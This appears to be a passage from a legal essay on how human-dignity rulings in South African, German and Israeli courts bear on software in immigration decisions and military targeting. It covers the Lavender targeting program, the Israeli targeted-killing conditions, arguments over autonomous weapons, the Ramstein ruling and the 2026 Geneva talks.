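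Blocking a parent's identity number can also affect their children. GroundUp's *My parent's ID is blocked* answers a reader, now 24, who could not apply for an identity card at 16 because the department had blocked their father's number in 2017. GroundUp advises that the department must accept such applications, and that before any new block it must give written notice, hear the person, investigate and explain its decision.

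### Permits for foreign spouses

Dignity has affected immigration policy more directly in cases that involved no software. *Dawood* concerned a South African law that let the foreign spouse of a citizen apply for permanent residence from inside the country only while she held a valid temporary permit. If an official refused to extend that permit, she had to wait abroad. The couple then had to live apart or leave together, and poor couples could not afford to leave.

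The Constitutional Court of South Africa held that this violated dignity, which it understood to protect a couple's ability to live together. Parliament had to say when officials could refuse these permits, because the court did not think it enough to trust officials to respect the constitution. While parliament rewrote the law, officials could refuse a permit only for good cause.

This rule would also work quite well for software. A program with fixed rules could comply if parliament had approved the rules and each was a good cause. A trained model would recreate the original problem, because it might recommend refusal on a ground that parliament never chose, such as a large age gap between the spouses. The couple could show an official their lease, photographs and children's birth certificates, but a high score is not a good cause unless someone can name the fact behind it.

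### Benefits kept low to discourage migration

The German ruling on asylum seekers' benefits protects the subsistence minimum, the same guarantee that later limited sanctions on jobseekers. Parliament had left the cash rates for asylum seekers unchanged since 1993, although prices had risen considerably. In its *Headnotes to the judgment of the First Senate of 18 July 2012* (2012), the Federal Constitutional Court called the amount "evidently insufficient", which it had not said two years earlier about the ordinary rate of 345 euros. The refugee organisation PRO ASYL stated in *German Constitutional Court deems material reception conditions for asylum seekers in Germany* that asylum seekers received only about 60% of what the state considered the minimum for everyone else.

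The court ruled that supporters of the low rates could not justify them by arguing that higher rates would attract migrants. The guarantee is a human right, so it covers foreigners too, and the state may not compromise their dignity for the sake of migration policy. Parliament may pay a group less only if it can show, by a transparent calculation, that the group needs less.

This rule applies whether a person or a program calculates the payment. A program that correctly applied an unlawfully low rate would violate dignity every time. If an agency used a model to predict who will leave Germany soon and wanted to pay those people less, on the theory that they need fewer clothes and less furniture, it would have to prove that they need less. An accurate forecast of when they will leave does not prove that.

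In October 2022, the court was similarly strict about an assumption about behaviour. Parliament had cut benefits by 10% for single adults in shared accommodation because it assumed they saved money by shopping and cooking together. The court found no evidence that strangers in a hostel do so. A model that inferred the savings from statistics about other households would face the same objection.

### Detaining some people to deter others

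Israel's Supreme Court reviewed three successive laws on people who had entered from Egypt without permission. Most came from Eritrea and Sudan, and Israel could not in practice deport them to those countries. In *Adam v. Knesset* (2013), nine judges unanimously struck down a law that allowed the state to detain them for up to three years. The decision rested mainly on the right to liberty, but Edna Arbel, who wrote the lead opinion, also saw a violation of dignity. She was troubled by the aim of deterring future migrants, because a state that locks up one person to influence others uses that person as a means.

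The Knesset responded with a one-year limit on detaining new arrivals and an "open" centre in the desert, Holot, where residents had to report three times a day and spend the night. The law set no limit on how long they had to stay. A majority of the court struck down both parts in 2014. In *Desta v. Knesset* (2015), the court upheld most of a third version, including detention for three months, but found that a maximum of 20 months in Holot was disproportionate. That version presumably discouraged migrants as well, but the judges let most of it stand because it also served other purposes, such as easing pressure on crowded city districts.

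Arbel's objection closely resembles the German object formula, but the Israeli judges weighed the harm against the benefit, and a shorter detention could be lawful. If the only reason for detaining a man is the effect on people who have not yet left Eritrea, nothing about him can change the outcome. Having a program pick his name, at random or by date of arrival, would not help him.

Software that estimates whether he is likely to abscond at least assesses him individually. He can influence the estimate if it uses facts he can point to or improve, such as his address, job and record of keeping appointments, but not if it uses only his nationality and age. The error rate also matters much more here than at an airport. If a detention tool were as unreliable as the passenger matches, and no one checked its results, five out of six detainees would be held by mistake.

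### Software in visa and asylum offices

Germany's migration office has used a program to read the phones of asylum seekers who had no valid passport. The program listed the languages in their messages, the countries they had called and the places the phone had been, so that officials could check what people said about their origin. On 16 February 2023, the Federal Administrative Court decided in favour of an Afghan woman because the office had read her phone at the very start, without first considering milder means, such as checking her other documents. The court applied the requirement of necessity, and the office may still use the program when nothing milder works.

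The same year, Canada's Federal Court heard *Haghshenas*, in which a man refused a work permit complained about Chinook, a program that gathers application details for immigration officers to process. The judge replied that an officer, not the software, had made the decision, and asked only whether the refusal was reasonable and the procedure fair. Under the SCHUFA judgment, an EU court would also have to ask how strongly the officer had relied on the program's output.

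## Targeted killing in Israel and weapons that select their own targets

How much an officer relies on a program matters most when the officer is choosing whom to kill, because no later appeal can correct a mistake. Israel's Supreme Court has discussed dignity in several cases reviewing the army's methods. None of these cases involved software, but a December 2006 judgment set conditions for killing suspected terrorists that are precise enough to apply to a program that proposes targets. Two earlier rulings show how much weight the court gives dignity when it conflicts with national security.

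### Prisoners held as bargaining chips

In 1986 and 1987 Israeli forces brought a group of Lebanese men to Israel, where courts convicted them of belonging to hostile organisations and taking part in attacks. After the men had served their sentences, the state kept them in prison under an emergency detention law. It agreed that they were not dangerous but wanted to exchange them for missing Israelis, above all Ron Arad, an air force navigator who had come down in Lebanon.

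In *Does v. Ministry of Defense* (2000), Israel's Supreme Court ruled six to three for the detainees. Aharon Barak, then the court's president, wrote for the majority that a person in this position is "perceived as a means to achieving a goal" and that other people hold the key to his prison. Nothing the prisoner does can affect how long he stays. This reasoning is very close to the German object formula.

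But Barak had already written those words in November 1997, when the case first came before the court, and had then voted to keep the men in prison, convinced that releasing them would almost certainly harm national security. In 2000 he described the harm to dignity in the same way but gave it more weight. He now held that judges could not presume parliament had meant to allow such severe harm when it wrote the general words "national security" into the law. If parliament wanted such detentions, it would have to authorise them expressly, and the court could then test the new law against the Basic Law on Human Dignity and Liberty. Under Germany's absolute guarantee of dignity, the finding that detention harmed the men's dignity would have decided the case both times.

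The ruling also had limited effect. The Los Angeles Times' *Israel Court Bars 'Bargaining Chip' Detentions* reported that 13 detainees would go free, while the two most prominent would stay in custody because the government considered them dangerous in their own right. In 2002 the Knesset passed a law that lets the army detain members of a force fighting Israel. The court later considered whether the army may keep the bodies of dead enemies for use in negotiations. Versa's *Laws of war* reports that the court first held that the regulation the army relied on gave it no such power. The court reversed this after a further hearing in September 2019.

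### Residents sent to warn a wanted man

During the Palestinian uprising that began in 2000, Israeli soldiers who had surrounded a house sometimes sent a neighbour to tell a wanted man to come out. In August 2002 a Palestinian villager named Abu Muhsan died while doing this. The army then wrote rules for what it called the Early Warning procedure. The neighbour had to agree, soldiers could not threaten him, and the commander had to believe the neighbour would be safe. The army said it had used the procedure hundreds of times and that this saved lives, because soldiers do not have to storm a house if the man inside surrenders.

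In *Adalah Legal Center for Arab Minority Rights in Israel v. IDF* (2005), three judges of the Israeli Supreme Court declared the procedure unlawful. Barak relied on the international law of occupation, which forbids an army to use residents for its military needs and obliges it to protect their lives and dignity. He doubted that many residents would feel free to refuse, or that a commander could know in advance whether the task was dangerous. Dorit Beinisch emphasized dignity more. She wrote that a man surrounded by armed soldiers cannot really refuse, so the procedure severely violates his free will and his human dignity.

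Mishael Cheshin agreed, but reluctantly. He imagined a father who comes back from the shop to find soldiers around his house, with his wife and eight children inside, and asks to call his family out himself. The ruling forbids the soldiers to let him. Cheshin was swayed partly by the concern that soldiers in the field are tempted to depart from careful rules when they are in danger, and become less cautious as the work becomes routine. His point applies just as well to an officer reviewing a long list of targets.

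Eyal Benvenisti, an expert witness for the human rights groups that brought the case, thought a loudspeaker might be able to replace the neighbour. Where it could, a machine would have protected the neighbour's dignity better than any arrangement that relied on people, because the army would have had no reason to involve him.

### The conditions for a targeted killing

In the same years, the army was killing people it believed were planning or carrying out attacks. According to the groups that challenged this policy, by the end of 2005 the army had killed almost 300 members of armed organisations and about 150 bystanders. On 14 December 2006, in *Public Committee Against Torture v. Government*, Barak, Rivlin and Beinisch rejected the groups' petition and refused to declare targeted killing either always lawful or always unlawful.

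The judges applied customary international law, which protects civilians from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". A civilian takes a direct part if he plans an attack, gathers intelligence for it or drives ammunition to where others will fire it. Selling the fighters food or medicine, giving them money or spreading their propaganda does not count. Someone who fought once and then gave it up regains his protection, but a committed member of an armed group does not regain it each time he goes home to rest.

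Even when a person has lost this protection, the army must meet four conditions. Barak listed the investigation before the harm to bystanders, but an army would encounter them in this order:

1. It must have properly verified information about the person's identity and activity, and it bears a heavy burden of proof.
2. It may not kill him if it can use a less harmful means, such as arrest and trial, without too much risk to soldiers or bystanders.
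3. The harm it expects to cause to innocent bystanders must be in proportion to the military advantage.
4. After the attack, independent investigators must check whether it identified the right person and examine the circumstances.

Dignity plays a modest role in this judgment. Barak wrote that even unlawful fighters were created in God's image and that the state should respect their dignity. Eliezer Rivlin called dignity a supreme principle that covers everyone in wartime, and said the duty to arrest a terrorist where possible comes partly from it. Neither thought dignity forbade the killing itself. The court also accepted that an army may fire at a sniper on a balcony even if it hits an innocent neighbour. The German aircraft ruling, issued ten months earlier, does not contradict this, because it did not cover war.

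### Programs that propose people to kill

The most detailed account of targeting software in Gaza is an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, which the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call published in April 2024. Six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war told him about a program called Lavender. Trained on data about known members of the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, it gave nearly everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be members too. Early in the war, the officers said, it had marked as many as 37,000 people.

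The army disputes this. It told The Guardian, which published the officers' accounts at the same time, that it has no AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described the program as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must examine every target independently and verify that it is lawful. The army has been more open about another program, the Gospel, which recommends targets to human analysts. The officers' account is well sourced, but outsiders have not been able to inspect either program.

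If the officers are right, the army would have found it very hard to meet the condition about information. They said that staff checked several hundred of Lavender's names by hand and found about 90% correct. If that rate held for the whole list, around 3,700 people were on it by mistake. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

A high score is mostly information about people who resemble the target. It can still be useful, since an informer's tip is also only probably true and the court did not demand certainty. An officer can check either one against other evidence, such as an intercepted call in which the man discusses an attack, but not in 20 seconds. Spending an hour on each of 37,000 names would occupy about 250 officers for a month, which a large army could manage.

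Lavender also seems to have measured similarity to militants rather than participation in fighting. The officers said it sometimes picked out police officers and civil defence workers because they communicated in similar ways to militants. The 2006 judgment lets the army treat a man as a continuing participant if he belongs to an armed group and fights for it repeatedly. A policeman who directs traffic does not meet that test, whatever his score. But the army says the program only suggests where analysts should look. If analysts then build a separate case against each person, the army can satisfy the condition.

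A score does not show whether soldiers could arrest the man instead. Barak thought arrest was most practical where the army controls the territory, as it does in much of the West Bank. In Gaza in late 2023 arrest would rarely have been possible, so this condition probably ruled out few strikes there, but someone still has to consider it each time. According to +972, another program, called Where's Daddy?, alerted the army when a marked man came home, and the army often bombed the house because he was easiest to find there, though he was also most likely to be with his family.

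On the condition about bystanders, the judges contrasted shooting the sniper on the balcony with an air strike on his house that hits dozens of residents and passers-by, which they considered disproportionate. Abraham's sources said that early in the war the army would accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill a junior member of Hamas, and in some cases more than 100 to kill a senior commander. In December 2024 The New York Times reported that an order from the first day of the war let mid-ranking officers approve strikes endangering up to 20 civilians. The army acknowledged that its rules had changed but said it had followed the law.

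A fixed threshold for civilian deaths may be harmless if it only determines which officer has to approve a strike. If officers treat it as an allowance, they are not weighing the advantage of killing a particular man against the likely deaths of his neighbours, as the court required. The same would be true if clerks had drawn up the list, but the software supplied thousands of junior targets, whose deaths bring the least advantage.

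Software might help investigators. If the army stores each person's data and score as they stood at the time, an investigator can see why the program marked him and whether an analyst looked at anything else. If the army overwrites them, she cannot check the decision, just as an expert cannot check a speed camera's reading if the camera has not saved its measurements. The number of strikes is a bigger obstacle to investigation, because the findings on even one strike can take years. In July 2002 a one-tonne bomb killed Salah Shehadeh, who led Hamas's armed wing, and more than a dozen civilians. The commission that investigated the attack reported in 2011.

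No court is reported to have ruled on Lavender, the Gospel or any similar system, so the four conditions apply to them only by inference. An Israeli ruling would probably come late, because under the 2006 judgment judges can review such attacks only afterwards, mainly by checking the investigators' decisions.

### The claim that a machine's decision to kill violates dignity

With the programs in Gaza, a person still approved the strike, even if the review was brief. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, notes that people commonly define autonomous weapons as systems that, once activated, can "identify, select and engage targets without human intervention". Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) refers to growing reports that armies already use such weapons in battle, and Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity*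 (2026) gives Ukraine as an example.

In 2013 Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was then the UN's expert on extrajudicial executions, called for a moratorium on these weapons. He conceded that robots would not act out of panic or revenge, do not rape, and might save lives in some circumstances. One of his objections, which he developed in later articles, did not depend on how often they made mistakes. He argued that a machine that determines when to use force against people reduces them to objects. It applies force that someone programmed in advance, no human considers at the time whether there is another way out, and the person in danger cannot appeal to anyone's humanity.

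Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn made a similar argument in *The Morality of Autonomous Robots* (2013), comparing the weapon to a sophisticated mousetrap. They wrote that people may leave a trap to kill a mouse, but a human being is entitled to more dignity. Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019), advised campaigners to put dignity first because objections about mistakes weaken as the technology improves. Their prediction about the technology has held up well. Campaigners therefore need an argument that still applies to accurate weapons, but this doesn't show that the dignity argument is correct.

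No court is known to have held that a machine's decision to kill violates dignity regardless of how accurate the machine is, but two human rights bodies have called for limits on autonomous weapons. In 2015 the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights said that any machine autonomy in selecting human targets should be subject to "meaningful human control". In 2018 the UN Human Rights Committee wrote that states should not develop or use autonomous weapons unless it is established that their use complies with the right to life. Both statements interpret treaties and carry some authority, but they are not court judgments, and the second would allow a weapon whose use was shown to comply.

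### A bomb does not deliberate either

The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher rejected the argument in *Are Autonomous Weapons Systems a Threat to Human Dignity?* (2016). He thought people invoke dignity far too freely, and that the word should refer to what happens to actual individuals. A family in an air raid is in the same position whether a pilot or a program released the bomb, so if their dignity is violated in one case, it is violated in the other.

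Amanda Sharkey, a British computer scientist, opposes the weapons but reached a similar conclusion in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2019), because other ways of killing in war seem just as undignified. She would rather base the case against them on their poor ability to tell fighters from civilians and on the need for meaningful human control.

Heyns's supporters can reply that a person, not the bomb, chooses the target. This distinction is real, but it is less sharp than it sounds. A gunner who shells a wood chooses the wood and never learns who was in it. If a commander instead sends an autonomous drone over the same wood for an hour, with instructions to attack only men carrying rifles, she has chosen the place, the time and the kind of target. The drone spares a woman gathering firewood, whom the shelling would have killed. It is hard to see why shelling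 would respect the dignity of the people in the wood more than the drone does.

One could answer that indiscriminate shelling and landmines, which kill whoever steps on them, also violate dignity, and many people would agree. But the objection would then be to killing people without regard to who they are, and it might apply less to an accurate autonomous weapon than to older weapons.

Birnbacher's point about the family also has a weakness, because the state can violate someone's dignity without that person noticing, for instance by secretly recording their private life. The German judges in the aircraft case likewise looked at what the state was doing to the passengers, not at how the passengers would feel. An autonomous attack may therefore violate its victims' dignity even though they suffer no more than they would in other attacks, but those who see a violation still have to explain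 what it consists of.

Heyns's remark about appealing to someone's humanity offers one explanation. Soldiers sometimes spare enemies they could lawfully kill. In his memoir of the First World War, the poet Robert Graves describes seeing a German soldier taking a bath when he looked through his telescopic sight. Graves disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed the rifle to his sergeant, who shot the German. The man had the chance of mercy that Heyns wanted to preserve, but it did not save him. That chance may still be worth something, but a right to it would be a right to an enemy who might hesitate. Most pilots and gunners cannot offer that because they never see the people they kill.

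The German test is whether anything about the person can change the outcome, and it does not clearly help Heyns either. A drone that holds its fire when a man drops his rifle and raises his hands responds to what he does, unlike a shell already in the air. To condemn the drone anyway, Heyns also needs the premise that only a human being can recognise another as a person. German judges might accept this premise, but they have not held it so far.

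A narrower version of the argument seems more convincing. If a soldier kills a man, someone should be able to give the reason, for example that the man was aiming a rocket launcher, and an investigator should be able to check it. If a trained model selected the man because of a pattern in his movements and phone calls, there may be no reason that anyone can state, even if the model is usually right. This objection applies equally to a weapon that fires by itself and to an officer who approves a name after 20 seconds. It does not apply to a ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles.

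### The Ramstein ruling and people abroad

A German court that accepted Heyns's argument would face a further difficulty, because the people such weapons kill mostly live in other countries. The Federal Constitutional Court considered what Germany owes to people abroad in its ruling of 15 July 2025 on Ramstein, an American air base in western Germany. American forces can steer drones through the base, as DW's *US drone war* (2025) explains. Two Yemeni men, who had lost two relatives in a 2012 American strike on the village of Khashamer, complained that Germany had failed to protect their family from this use of the base.

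They had won a partial victory in 2019, when a higher administrative court in Münster found that Germany had to assure itself that American drone operations in the men's home region were lawful, but did not have to close Ramstein to those operations, according to ICRC's *Germany, Germany's Duty of Protection Regarding US Drone Strikes in Yemen*. The Federal Administrative Court overturned this in 2020 because it thought the government's diplomatic efforts were enough, according to *No responsibility, no consequences* by ECCHR, the human rights group that supported the men.

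The constitutional court also ruled against them, but it accepted that Germany can have a concrete duty to protect foreigners abroad. According to AP's *Top German court rejects case over US drone strikes in Yemen* (2025), this duty requires a "sufficient connection" to German state authority and a serious danger that the other state is systematically violating international law. The court left open whether relaying signals through Ramstein was a sufficient connection, because the complaint failed on the second condition. The court gave considerable weight to the German government's view that the American criteria for lawful targets were defensible.

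JURIST's *Germany top court dismisses case challenging US use of air base* (2025) reports that the complainants relied on the right to life and physical integrity in Article 2(2). A teaching note, Alpmann Schmidt's *Schutzpflicht der Bundesrepublik Deutschland gegenüber im Ausland lebenden Ausländern* (2025), also lists the dignity clause, Article 1(1), among the provisions at issue. German judges regularly cite that clause when they derive a duty to protect life, because it obliges the state to protect dignity as well as respect it, so citing it does not mean that the court applied the object formula. Judges also leave the government much more latitude over how to protect people than over whether to kill them.

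American crews operated the drones over Yemen, so the ruling did not concern autonomous weapons. The two conditions could still matter if an ally ran targeting software on servers in Germany. Claimants would need evidence that the software systematically led to unlawful attacks, and armies keep such evidence secret. A leaked error rate might help them, particularly if officers were not really checking the results. But the court has not been eager to develop the test. Völkerrechtsblog's *Discretion without Limits* criticises it for missing the chance to apply the Ramstein criteria in a later case about German arms exports.

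### The decision in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 parties. On 5 September 2026 they agreed on a text defining the weapons, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Human Rights Watch called the talks' final report significantly watered down, but noted that a record number of states now supported negotiations on binding rules.

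At a conference on 21 November, governments agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons and gave experts two years to draw up a text. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reports that they did not decide whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed spending five years on a nonbinding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules. *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (JURIST, 2026) blames these two countries for the lack of a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The title of Ziegler's article, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026), seems a fair description of the result, though a deadline for a text is more than the earlier talks had produced.

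In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, pressed governments during the conference to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force". Since 2021 it has recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting those that target objects such as missiles or tanks. A treaty along these lines would give Heyns most of what he wanted without requiring proof that the weapons violate dignity. It would still have to define control, because a commander who sends a drone over a wood for an hour and an officer who approves a name in 20 seconds can both say they exercised it.
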